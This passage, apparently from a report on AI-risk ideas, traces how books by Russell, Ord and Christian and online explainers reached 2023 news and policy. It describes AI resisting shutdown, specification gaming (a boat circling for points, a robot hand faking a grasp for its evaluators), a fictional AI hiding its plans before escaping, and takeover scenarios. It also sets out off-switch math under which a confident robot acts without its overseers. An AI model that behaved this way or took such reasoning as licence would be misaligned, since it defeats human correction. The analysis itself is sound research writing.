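Turing's idea of turning off the power may not work, Russell argues, because a machine with an errand to finish has a reason to disable its switch: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". His remedy is to stop giving machines fixed objectives. A machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, should start out uncertain what they are, and should learn about them from what people do. Such a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, proved this for a simple game between a human and a robot:

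1. The robot has an action in mind. It is worth some amount *U* to the human, but the robot has only probabilities for *U*.
2. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce its plan and wait.
3. If it waits, the human, who knows *U*, lets it go ahead when *U* is positive and switches it off when *U* is negative.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. The robot's options are then worth:

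- acting: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Waiting is the best option, and it is worth 4 more than acting because that is the expected harm the human prevents (0.2 × 20). The robot defers to the human without needing a special rule about obedience, because the human's decision reflects information the robot lacks. In Russell's own example, a robot considers booking a hotel room whose value to its owner might be anything from −40 to +60. Booking immediately is worth 10 on average, and asking first is worth 18.

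The result depends on the robot's uncertainty and the human's competence. If the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, acting and waiting are both worth 10, so it gains nothing by waiting. If the human sometimes chooses wrongly, with the same probability *e* whether the action is good or bad, waiting in the original example is worth 8(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 8 − 12*e*. This is less than 4, the value of acting, when the human is wrong more than a third of the time, and the robot then does better to act without waiting.

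| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a human who never errs | Advantage of waiting | Human error rate above which the robot should act alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 4 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

A very confident robot will therefore defer only to an almost perfect supervisor. Sometimes people would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. Instead of the flat error rate used here, they use a more realistic model in which people make more mistakes when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Wängberg and colleagues, extended the analysis to any pattern of belief and human error, and found that the robot's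 choice depends on only five statistics.

A machine that learns becomes more confident over time, which is a problem if it has ruled out the truth from the start. Russell describes a robot that assumes its owner values a paperclip at between 25 and 75 cents, when she values it at 12. The more it watches her, the surer it becomes that the answer is 25. Eventually it stops asking permission and pursues the wrong objective, like the machines it was meant to replace. Russell's solution is never to rule out any possible preference, but he admits that he knows of no working robot that can do this.

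The game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), again co-authored by Russell, dropped that assumption. In its example, a user who wants to delete some files knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and her AI assistant knows whether its code suits the old system or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Running old code gains 3 on the old system and loses 1 on the new one. Running new code gains 5 on the new system and loses 5 on the old one, which it crashes.

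If the assistant always asks, the user does best to refuse on the old system and agree on the new, for an average gain of 1. The best plan is for the assistant to run old code without asking and ask only about new code, which raises the average to 1.75. It then acts without asking her half the time, even though she makes no mistakes and its goals are the same as hers. This matters for Russell's larger hope because a superintelligence would presumably know much that its supervisors did not.

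The off-switch game shows that uncertainty about what people want can make a machine willing to be switched off, under conditions that nobody yet knows how to guarantee. This remedy is much harder to explain than the problem it addresses, because a reporter can explain the problem in a sentence about King Midas but needs a worked example to explain the remedy.

### Ord's definition and his numbers

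Ord gave the public argument a numerical estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes his definition of such a catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Besides extinction and irreversible collapse, Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, counts an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives in a terrible and permanent form. He gave examples of collapse and dystopia to Andy Fitch, who interviewed him for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*. After a collapse, people might live as foragers forever in a ruined environment, and in a dystopia, a totalitarian regime might take over the world and never fall.

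Under this definition, a permanent global tyranny that killed nobody would be an existential catastrophe, but a disaster that killed billions would not be if humanity eventually recovered. *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, treats loss of potential as one of several competing definitions, some of which refer to lost value instead. Ord's figures can't be applied unchanged in official papers that use narrower definitions. His 1 in 10 for AI is an estimate of the chance that humanity loses its potential, not the chance that AI kills everyone.

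The estimates cover the hundred years after he wrote.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI that is not aligned with human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Human-made risks nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks, such as dystopias and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
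| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All existential risks together | 1 in 6 |

AI is by far the largest risk on Ord's list. He rates it a hundred times as dangerous, in this sense, as nuclear war or climate change. He compares the total risk, 1 in 6, to Russian roulette. In April, a month after the book came out, that figure appeared in the headline of AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). The article kept Ord's distinction between killing billions and ending humanity's prospects.

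Ord relied for these figures on what he calls evidential probabilities, which are judgements from the best available evidence. He says he could not calculate the figures as an insurer would. A scientist might want a thousand trials to measure a 1% risk, he told Fitch, and nobody can run such trials for the end of civilisation. For AI he cited a 2016 survey of more than three hundred machine-learning researchers, who on average gave a 50% chance that by 2061 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. He compared humanity's position after that with that of chimpanzees today, and added that the researchers trying to align AI had found it harder than outsiders might expect.

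The survey covers only the arrival of such machines. If the chance that they arrive within the century is at least one half, a total risk of 1 in 10 implies that the chance of catastrophe once they exist is at most about 1 in 5. There is much less evidence for that figure than for the chance of arrival.

Ord warned that his estimates were not "completely objective" and that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", which puts his 1 in 10 for AI anywhere from about 3% to 30%. Michael Aird, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, admired the book but thought even this range was too precise for a subject where an estimate might be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Aird also could not tell whether the AI figure covered only a system that seizes control, which is Ord's main concern, or also the gradual handover of power to machines and the deliberate misuse of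 AI, which Ord mentions too.

The most serious criticism is that nobody should base policy on such figures. Governments have to set priorities, and a 10% chance of extinction within a few decades would put AI at or near the top of any list. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts this but argues that the forecasts are far too unreliable to guide such decisions. The blogger titotal explains in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* why past data cannot settle how large the risk is. The trend in deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a very low risk of extinction from present technology, but the worry is about future systems.

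Ord's reply, as he told Fitch, is that people cannot learn from a mistake in the usual way if nobody survives to correct it. He granted that his alternative was a "less certain kind of conjecture" and might lead institutions to overreact. This is a good defence of making a judgement but a weaker defence of his particular estimate, since someone could start from the same survey and chimpanzee example and reach 1 in 100 without making any error that Ord could identify. His estimate is best read as showing how worried one careful philosopher was in 2020.

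Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argued that the high estimates, if right, tend to weaken the case for making prevention an overwhelming priority. If humanity faced a 1 in 6 risk of existential catastrophe every century, its chance of surviving ten centuries would be about 16%, so avoiding one catastrophe would probably not extend its survival by much. Ord's position depends on the danger being temporary. He calls the present a precipice because he thinks of it as a narrow ledge that humanity can follow to somewhere safer.

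In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said none of the estimates had moved far, though he called the picture for AI mixed. He noted that the leading systems of 2019 were game-playing agents that relentlessly pursued victory, and that the scenario in his book did not directly apply to language models, which are not agents by nature. He expected people to build agents out of them, as they since have. But anyone who quoted his 1 in 10 figure about ChatGPT in 2023 was using an estimate he had made with a different kind of system in mind.

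### Christian's failures that had already happened

Many of the cases in Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* had already happened, so he did not need to estimate a probability. Christian is a writer on computer science rather than a laboratory scientist, and he worked as a reporter would. Polhemus (2020), in *Brown CS Alum Brian Christian's Third Book Addresses Machine Learning*, quotes him on four years of research. According to a review of the book in a forensic psychiatry journal, he had hundreds of conversations with experts.

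The AI researcher Rohin Shah, who summarised the book when it came out, lists the cases near the beginning. They include facial recognition that failed on minorities, language models that had learned gender bias, a neural network that had learned that asthma protected people from pneumonia, and an image program that labelled Black people as gorillas. The last case is unrelated to Russell's gorillas, but a newspaper search for the word would mix up the two.

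Christian's best-known case of bias is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. According to the study-guide publisher SuperSummary, his introduction recounts how the news organisation ProPublica examined the program's scores in Florida in 2016. ProPublica objected that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white defendants who did not reoffend to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the program's maker, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

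Both sides could be right. In an invented example with two groups, 60% of the people rated high-risk in each group reoffend, as do 20% of those rated low-risk, so a rating means the same thing in both groups. If the first group has 100 people and 75 are rated high-risk, 50 people reoffend and 50 do not. Of the 50 who do not, 30 were rated high-risk, or 60%. If the second group has 100 people and 25 are rated high-risk, 30 people reoffend and 70 do not. Of those 70, 10 were rated high-risk, or 14%. When groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can satisfy both ideas of fairness, so somebody has to choose between them, and telling a program to be accurate does not settle which to choose.

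The matching example of a badly specified reward comes from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic, was training an AI to win the race and rewarded it for points, which seemed a reasonable stand-in for winning. According to Readsome's *The Alignment Problem*, a summary of the book, the boat found a spot where it could collect points indefinitely and circled there, hitting walls and catching fire, without finishing the race. Researchers call it *specification gaming* when an AI system satisfies the letter of its objective in a way its designers did not want.

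*The Alignment Problem* describes courts that wanted justice but asked for a risk score, and Amodei, who wanted a program that would win but asked it for points. By putting such cases in one book, Christian presented bias and runaway objectives as forms of the same problem, that people cannot easily write down what they value. A reader could accept this without any opinion on superintelligence. Cathy O'Neil, whose *Weapons of Math Destruction* is about the harm that algorithms already do, praised the book, according to Polhemus. *Brian Christian's The Alignment Problem*, a review from the Lieber Institute at West Point, presented it to military lawyers as a cautionary tale about autonomous weapons, though Christian barely mentions them.

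This breadth makes the book's influence harder to trace. An official who cites *The Alignment Problem* may be thinking of biased algorithms in courts, machines that escape control, or both. The book's cases are also limited as evidence. The boat going in circles shows that designers can misjudge rewards, but not that a more capable system would resist correction. For that claim, Christian's readers still need an argument like Russell's.

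### The three books compared

| | *Human Compatible* | *The Precipice* | *The Alignment Problem* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Dry and humorous, confident that a better design exists | Grave about this century, hopeful about the ones after it | Narrative, with researchers as the main characters |
| Author's authority | Co-author of the standard AI textbook | Oxford philosopher who has advised the UK prime minister's office; no background in building AI | Established science writer, with access to the researchers |
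| Evidence | Thought experiments, a mathematical model and the example of social media | A survey of experts, comparison with other species and personal judgement | Documented failures and interviews |
| Easiest thing to reuse | King Midas, the gorillas | 1 in 6 overall, 1 in 10 for AI | COMPAS, the boat race |

Reviews suggest that all three books were accessible to busy readers. The *Financial Times* praised Russell's "laconic style", and *The New York Review of Books* found *The Precipice* brisk and highly readable, with some 250 pages of text and another 200 of notes and appendices. Hamilton (2024), in *The Human Implications of AI with Brian Christian*, reports that *The New York Times* named *The Alignment Problem* among the five best books on AI. Tabitha Goldstaub, whom Russell's publisher describes as head of the UK government's AI Council, also praised his book.

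A reporter who consulted all three books in 2023 and found them in agreement would have been hearing largely from one circle of people. Christian supplied praise for *Human Compatible*, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Brian Christian* lists him as an affiliate of Russell's research centre at Berkeley. Ord built his discussion of AI mainly around Bostrom's scenario.

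## Online explainers and first uses by governments, 2015–2022

In early 2023, a reporter or ministerial adviser could have learned most of these arguments in an hour without opening a book. Free online explainers had presented them since 2015, and some credited Bostrom throughout. A line of Bostrom's in a newspaper may therefore have come from a blog, and small differences in wording sometimes show which one.

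### Wait But Why

In January 2015 Tim Urban published a two-part post about superintelligence on his blog, Wait But Why (2015). By the day the second part appeared, readers had shared the first about 22,000 times on social media. Four months later Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, wrote in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (2015) that the posts were probably among the most-read introductions to the subject since the futurist Ray Kurzweil's book a decade earlier. He liked the posts but corrected them at length.

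Urban had found the idea of dangerous robots silly before he started reading, so he explained it with a story. A fifteen-person company builds Turry, a machine whose one goal is to write and test as many cards reading "We love our customers" as it can, and to keep improving. One day it asks for samples of everyday slang. Fearing that a competitor will beat them, the engineers break a safety rule and connect it to the internet for an hour. A month later everyone on Earth is dead, and the machine goes on to cover the planet with stacks of cards.

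Urban then explained the story in Bostrom's terms. Turry played dumb during the "covert preparation phase", the internet connection was its "escape", and the poisoning was its "strike". The story has the same lesson as the paperclip maximiser, but Urban added a commercial reason for the trivial goal and staff who knowingly break the rule.

Urban's simplifications mostly made things sound more certain. He wrote that an AI's motivation is "whatever we programmed its motivation to be". Muehlhauser replied that most AI programs of the day had no goals at all, and that Apple's assistant Siri seemed to follow a long list of rules. Urban reported that experts disagreed about how fast a takeoff would be, but he gave his fictional AI, Turry, a fast one and called any attempt to contain a superintelligence "laughable". Muehlhauser pointed out that expecting a very quick jump from human-level AI to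 superintelligence was still a minority view.

An article that says experts expect superintelligence in 2060 may well be drawing on Urban, who estimated that date himself. He reported a survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. The median answers also gave a 10% chance of superintelligence following within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. Urban guessed that the respondents would have given even odds for about twenty years, which he added to 2040 to get 2060. Later in the post he attributes 2060 to "the median expert", though the survey had not asked for a date for superintelligence. Muehlhauser also objected to the 2040 starting point, because it pooled several surveys, including some of people who were mostly not AI scientists. The most-cited AI scientists had said 2050.

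Vocabulary can also date a source, so someone who wrote about "unfriendly AI" in 2023 had probably been reading something old. Urban used Yudkowsky's terms, "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" AI. Muehlhauser mentioned that MIRI had begun to say "alignment" instead, because "Friendly" made people think of C-3PO from *Star Wars*.

The images are less help in telling Urban's influence from Bostrom's, because Urban reused so many of them. He quoted Bostrom's passage about children playing with a bomb, and retold the fable of the sparrows and the example of electrodes in the brain. But he used his own example for the gap between people and a superintelligence, a chimpanzee that can't understand that anyone *built* a skyscraper.

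### Vox and the videos

Vox published Kelsey Piper's *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* on 21 December 2018. Piper began with Hawking's and Musk's warnings and wrote that these "grand worries are rooted in research" at Oxford and Berkeley. The rest of the article consisted of nine questions and answers.

Piper's main scenario applies Bostrom's argument about resources to a more serious goal. Someone asks an AI system to estimate a number with high confidence. More computers would increase its confidence, so it kills everyone with a biological weapon and takes over the world's hardware. Piper also described real failures. In one, researchers wanted simulated creatures to jump and scored them on how high their feet rose, but the creatures evolved into tall poles that flipped over instead.

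Piper's article was journalism, so other reporters could cite it without seeming to rely on a campaign. Campaigners also valued it. The EA Handbook (2020), an introductory course on effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), linked to it at the start of its AI readings.

Robert Miles also explained AI risk on YouTube. A Rob Miles, presumably the same man, left an early comment under Muehlhauser's reply, saying that Urban "got much closer than almost anything" he had seen for that audience. In the summer of 2015, Miles described a hypothetical stamp-collecting machine on the channel Computerphile. The machine starts by bidding in online auctions and eventually identifies people as a source of the carbon, hydrogen and oxygen that stamps are made of. A reference to a stamp collector is therefore better evidence of Miles's influence than of Bostrom's.

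His 2017 video on the "stop button", which has had more than a million views, concerns a robot that is making tea and is about to step on a baby. Its owner reaches for the button, and the robot fights her off, because a robot that stops makes no tea. The obvious repair is to reward it for being stopped. Burden and colleagues summarise a result by Nate Soares and others on why this is hard:

- If shutdown is worth too little to the machine, it has a reason to resist.
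- If shutdown is worth too much, it has a reason to make people press the button.
- If the designers make it indifferent, it has a reason to take large risks and to force a shutdown unless they pay off.

Russell's off-switch game is an attempt to escape this problem, which Miles could show in a few minutes with a cup of tea.

By May 2023, Wikipedia's article *AI alignment* introduced the problem with the same 1960 sentence by Norbert Wiener that Russell quotes in *Human Compatible*, so a speaker could have quoted Wiener that year without having read Russell. The analogy of an alien civilisation announcing its arrival had also appeared elsewhere, in a 2014 newspaper article that Russell wrote with Hawking and two others. Muehlhauser, who knew the analogy was Russell's, predicted that people would credit Hawking because he was more famous.

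### The boat race in detail

Burden and colleagues describe safety research before 2014 as largely theoretical. Deep learning then gave researchers working systems to study, and some of the systems' failures were recorded on video. Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind began a public list of specification gaming cases in 2018. The list had about sixty entries by April 2020, when she and her colleagues published an illustrated article about such cases. UK government papers later cited Krakovna's work. The article mentions King Midas, so a reference to Midas in a text about AI does not necessarily come from Russell.

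The best-known entry is the CoastRunners boat that Christian also used, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described on OpenAI's website in December 2016. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around it. Clark and Amodei trained a program to play using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and more often repeats those that lead to a higher score. The program found a lagoon where three targets reappeared shortly after the boat hit them, and learned to circle there so that the boat reached them just as they came back. Its average score was about 20% higher than that of human players.

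The program had no reason to race. To illustrate with invented numbers that match this result, suppose the course takes 120 seconds and has 40 targets worth 100 points each. A boat that finishes earns 4,000 points and then stops scoring. A boat circling in the lagoon earns 300 points every 7.5 seconds, which adds up to 4,800 points in the same 120 seconds.

The designers could add a bonus for finishing, which would need to be worth more than 800 points. But the right size depends on things they may not know in advance:

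| Situation | Points from circling | Points from racing, without a bonus | Bonus needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 seconds, 7.5 seconds a circle | 4,800 | 4,000 | More than 800 |
| 120 seconds, 5 seconds a circle | 7,200 | 4,000 | More than 3,200 |
| 240 seconds, 7.5 seconds a circle | 9,600 | 4,000 | More than 5,600 |

In the second row, only the program's steering has improved, and a bonus that used to be large enough no longer works. This is a small example of Russell's point that a more capable machine does more damage with a bad objective.

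Clark and Amodei suggested other remedies, such as having the program learn from human players or from people's judgements of its behaviour. Krakovna and her colleagues' article describes a case where learning from people's judgements failed. Human evaluators watched a simulated robot hand through a camera and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was grasping the object.

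Clark and Amodei's boat is harder to dismiss than a thought experiment, which a sceptic can reject at any step by saying that nobody would give a machine that goal, or that a machine so clever would know better. Clark and Amodei wanted a program that raced, they chose a score, and anyone can watch the result. Nobody suspects a boat in a video game of malice, so the example also avoids the misunderstanding that Urban spent pages on. The outcome was not decided in advance, as it is in a thought experiment, and it surprised the people who built the program.

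The boat video is weaker evidence than it seems. Krakovna's list includes only failures, so it can't show how often designers get a reward wrong. The boat's failure was also harmless and obvious. Bostrom was worried about systems capable enough to hide a failure until nobody could correct it, and nobody had such a system in 2016. A legislator would be wrong to treat the video as proof of the whole argument, but also wrong to dismiss it as a glitch, because the program did exactly what its score rewarded.

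### Karnofsky, Carlsmith and 80,000 Hours

Three later explainers were written for readers who wanted a fuller case. Holden Karnofsky, then joint head of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, argued on his blog, Cold Takes, in 2021 that this could be the most important century in history. He said little there about what could be done, and began a second series on the threat of misaligned AI. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, he compared that threat to the *Terminator* films, "minus the time travel and the part where humans win". Most experts avoided the comparison, but Karnofsky evidently thought readers would make it anyway.

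Karnofsky's main change to Bostrom's argument was to drop the need for superintelligence. Because training a model takes far more computing power than running it, he estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That many copies might defeat humanity even if none was cleverer than a person. This version avoids the doubts about an intelligence explosion, but it requires the copies to share an aim and coordinate without people noticing.

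Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, wrote the most careful version of the argument in 2021, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. UK government papers later cited his report too.

| Premise | Estimate | Running product |
|---|---|---|
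| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its strategic position | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
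| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith multiplied his estimates for six premises and got about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in 2022. Critics could say which premise they rejected, which they could not do with Ord's single figure for AI. They could also see how sensitive the result was. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five estimates raises it to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to just under 2%. Open Philanthropy asked reviewers for their own estimates, which ranged from a tiny fraction of 1% to more than 75%. Soares, whose estimate was near the top, objected to the method because, he argued, people who multiply a long chain of probabilities tend to set each one too low. The opposite worry is that splitting the estimate into six premises makes guesses look like measurements.

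In August 2022, the career advice charity 80,000 Hours published a profile of AI risk by Benjamin Hilton, which drew on Carlsmith. Hilton added a survey of AI researchers and an estimate that only a few hundred people in the world worked directly on the problem. The estimate was intended for people choosing a career, but it was equally suitable for news stories.

### Official uses in 2021

The clearest official statement about misaligned AI before ChatGPT is in the UK Government's *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021. The government wrote that it "takes the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, along with "the unforeseeable changes that it would mean for the UK and the world". It said it would coordinate work across departments to "accurately assess long term AI safety and risks", and work with defence bodies and leading researchers on how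 to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". Five years earlier, the White House committee had decided that such worries should have little effect on policy.

The passage cites no source, so it counts as a shared idea. Specialists discuss the idea behind "non-aligned" but seldom use that term. The wording suggests that someone involved in the drafting had come across the argument, but does not show where. One possible route is the AI Council, which the UK Government credited with a "key role" in the strategy, and whose head, Tabitha Goldstaub, had praised *Human Compatible*. Her praise does not show that she wrote or influenced the sentence. The strategy's next paragraph covers deepfakes, disinformation and attacks on infrastructure as risks "here and now".

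On the day the strategy came out, the prime minister openly borrowed from Ord's work to discuss a different subject. Johnson (2021), in *PM speech at the UN General Assembly*, told delegates that the average mammal species lasts about a million years and that humanity has existed for about 200,000. If a million years were an eighty-year life, humanity would be sixteen. He then quoted "the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord" as saying that "we are just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble". *The Precipice* also compares humanity to a sixteen-year-old, so Johnson both quoted Ord and reused his example, which is good evidence that somebody in Downing Street knew Ord's work.

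But Johnson was talking about climate change, which Ord ranked far below AI. Johnson mentioned AI only as a way to help produce food. Anyone counting citations of Ord would score the speech highly, though it contains nothing about AI risk.

Ord also had direct access to government. He was a lead author of *Future Proof* (Ord and Mercer 2021), a report on extreme risks published in June 2021. His biography in the report mentions his book *The Precipice* and lists the Prime Minister's Office, the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science among the bodies he had advised. Any advice he gave them in person would not appear in citations.

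A minister came closer to naming a source for worries about AI in July 2021, when the Cabinet Office asked for evidence on national resilience. Penny Mordaunt, then Paymaster General, said that the government needed to follow bodies such as "the Oxford Institute on the Future of Humanity" on questions about "the prospects of humanity against AI, hostile acts and natural disasters". *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, quotes the remark. Mordaunt meant the Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom was director and Ord a researcher, but she did not name either man or any book. Her mistake with the name suggests that she knew the institute by reputation.

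Ord gave evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into how the country assesses and plans for extreme risks. This counts as an author quotation because the committee treated him as an authority. The committee's members included CSER's founder, Martin Rees, and a CSER affiliate, Des Browne. Two CSER staff also gave oral evidence, one of them on technological risk. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, CSER urged the Lords to look at how failures spread between critical systems, whereas Ord ranked separate threats. Rees had compared belief in a coming "singularity" to belief in the Rapture in his own book, *Our Final Century*, as Burden and colleagues recount. Any concern the peers had about extreme risks could have come from these closer sources rather than from *The Precipice*.

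Ord advised the United Nations on *Our Common Agenda*, the programme that Secretary-General António Guterres published in September 2021. He argued that international institutions should prepare for disasters worse than Covid-19, including existential ones. In it, Guterres wrote about future generations and threats to humanity's survival, and proposed regular reports on global risks. This is stronger evidence of Ord's influence than most quotations would be, since Guterres's office had asked for his advice.

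There is much less on AI. The United Nations (2021) proposed a Global Digital Compact, mainly about internet access, personal data, human rights online and misleading content. Guterres added that it could promote regulation of AI "to ensure that this is aligned with shared global values". "Aligned" may come from the alignment literature or be ordinary diplomatic English, and "this" could equally refer to the regulation or the AI, so the passage shows a shared idea at most. Elsewhere Guterres called large-scale disinformation "an existential risk to humanity", which is far from Ord's meaning of the term.

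Russell had the largest public platform of the year in December 2021, when BBC Radio 4 broadcast his four Reith Lectures, a series the BBC gives each year to a prominent thinker. The first was titled "The Biggest Event in Human History", the second covered weapons, the third covered jobs, and the last explained his remedy. The BBC is a public broadcaster and not part of the government, so the lectures are an official use only in a loose sense and count as an author quotation. They also gave British civil servants, MPs and producers the main argument of *Human Compatible* free and in Russell's own voice, so someone who invited him in 2023 could have heard the lectures without ever seeing the book.

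## The words, examples and figures reporters used in 2023

By the spring of 2023, news outlets were publishing glossaries for readers who had just heard of ChatGPT. Editors define words they expect readers to see elsewhere, so these glossaries are a rough guide to which terms from the older works had reached the general press.

### Alignment in the glossaries

TIME's *The A to Z of Artificial Intelligence*, published after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, defines 40 terms and has four cross-references. Most of the terms concern the technology or the business, such as "GPU" and "Lobbying". A few come from the dispute over whether AI threatens humanity.

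| Where the term comes from | TIME's entries |
|---|---|
| The older books and the circle around them | Alignment; Intelligence explosion; Paperclips; X-risk (short for existential risk) |
| AI safety circles around the time of ChatGPT | Shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction that stands for a language model behind a friendly mask |
| Critics of the AI companies | Stochastic parrots, a name for language models that string words together without understanding; Hype |

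The older works therefore account for about a tenth of the definitions. TIME credited none of the four to a person or a book, but it did not say who wrote the paper on stochastic parrots either, so this may just be house style. The entry on hype covers the charge that AI companies stoke fears of an apocalypse and so distract people from harm they already cause. Emily Bender, who co-wrote the parrots paper, made the same charge on Twitter after the extinction statement of 30 May, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

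"Alignment" meant different things in different outlets. TIME's writers used it much as Bostrom and Russell did, for the problem of an AI that might one day overpower its designers and harm people "in pursuit of arbitrary goals" or to gain power. A glossary in The Conversation defined the "alignment problem" as a gap between what people intend and what a system produces. Its example was the Google image program that labelled Black people as gorillas, which Brian Christian also uses in *The Alignment Problem*. Many outlets had reported the incident in 2015, so the only sign that the glossary drew on Christian's book is that it treats the incident as an alignment problem.

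The *Financial Times* used a third example on 15 April, in an article that Nerlich quotes at length. The article described researchers who had trained GPT-4 to refuse questions about self-harm. This example came from an AI company's work and has no obvious source in the books. It also makes the problem look easier to solve than Bostrom or Russell thought. A refusal shows that a company can train a chatbot not to give certain answers, but it doesn't show that a much more capable system would share people's goals. The article did, however, also call alignment "essentially an unsolved research problem".

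### Six versions of the paperclip story

Writers explaining how AI might kill everyone often used the paperclip maximiser. TIME gave it an entry. *The New York Times* used it in a June explainer, syndicated as Oman Observer's *How could AI destroy humanity?*. The news agency AFP put it under the heading "Paperclips of doom" on 27 June, in Inquirer's *Will AI really destroy humanity?* (2023). Nir Eisikovits, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, brought it up to reject it. His essay for The Conversation also ran as Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat* and, on 7 July, in Fortune (2023), so counting articles would count his use of the example three times. The Week's *AI* and a guide from the design magazine Dezeen also describe it.

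| Version | Whom the writer credits | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| TIME | Nobody | Stops people from switching it off, then razes nature and civilisation to build paperclip factories |
| *The New York Times*, in the Oman Observer | "The worriers" | Turns everything, people included, into paperclip factories |
| AFP, in the Inquirer | Bostrom | Converts the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips |
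| Eisikovits, in Scientific American | Bostrom | Destroys factories and causes car accidents to get materials |
| The Week | Nobody | Takes over nearly all human resources and may kill people who intervene |
| Dezeen | Bostrom | Uses any material it can find, including the atoms in human bodies |

All six examples are reused, and none of the writers mentions *Superintelligence* when telling the story, but small differences in wording give some idea of where they got it.

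AFP's wording came closest to the book's. It took the phrase "increasingly large chunks of the observable universe" from a sentence in Chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, without giving the title. But AFP's introduction to Bostrom closely resembles a sentence in a June 2016 *Guardian* article, which Nerlich reproduces. *The Guardian* wrote that an intelligence explosion would come when very clever machines "begin to design machines of their own", and AFP wrote that it would come when superintelligent machines "begin designing machines of their own". AFP's reporter was probably working at least partly from old newspaper articles, and by 2023 the Chapter 8 sentence, which is about paperclips, was also easy to find online.

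The *New York Times* version, in which people are turned into paperclip *factories*, probably comes from Bostrom's 2003 paper, or from one of its many retellings, rather than from the book. The paper refers to "paperclip manufacturing facilities", while in the book's sentence the Earth becomes paperclips.

Several writers repeated the paperclip story but missed its point. AFP used it to illustrate the intelligence explosion, which is a separate step in Bostrom's argument. *The New York Times* wrote that the machine "could get carried away", which suggests a loss of self-control, although Bostrom's machine does exactly what its goal requires. AFP also quoted Yoshua Bengio's warning about machines that have "a self-preservation goal", but in Bostrom's argument nobody has to give a machine that goal. TIME correctly explained that the AI would resist being switched off because a shutdown would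 mean fewer paperclips.

Eisikovits changed the example most. His machine wrecks factories and causes car accidents, a serious industrial disaster but far short of human extinction. He later describes it as satisfying an "itch for paper clips". He then objects that existing AI carries out specific tasks, cannot plan on this scale and has no independent access to critical infrastructure. This was largely fair as a description of the chatbots of mid-2023, but it does not answer Bostrom, who was not writing about existing machines. The essay also shows why naming Bostrom is poor evidence of agreeing with him.

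Other writers kept the structure of the paperclip story but changed the goal, presumably because the original sounded silly. Eisikovits described an AI that shuts down mobile networks and traffic lights to get a table at a popular restaurant. The Week offered, as a more plausible alternative, an AI that ends carbon emissions by ending humanity. This resembles Russell's example of a system that restores the oceans but uses up the oxygen. In the *New York Times* explainer, Connor Leahy, the founder of the AI company Conjecture, imagined a system that is told to make money and incites a revolution in a country where it holds oil futures.

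### Traces of Russell and Yudkowsky

Russell's examples are harder to find. Sigal Samuel's *The case for slowing down AI*, published by Vox in 2023, has a section headed "You get what you ask for, not what you want". The heading matches almost word for word a line Russell wrote in 2014 for the website Edge, in a passage comparing badly specified objectives to King Midas and the genie in the lamp. Samuel could have found the line without reading *Human Compatible* or Edge, because her article cites a survey of AI researchers that reproduces the whole passage as one of its questions.

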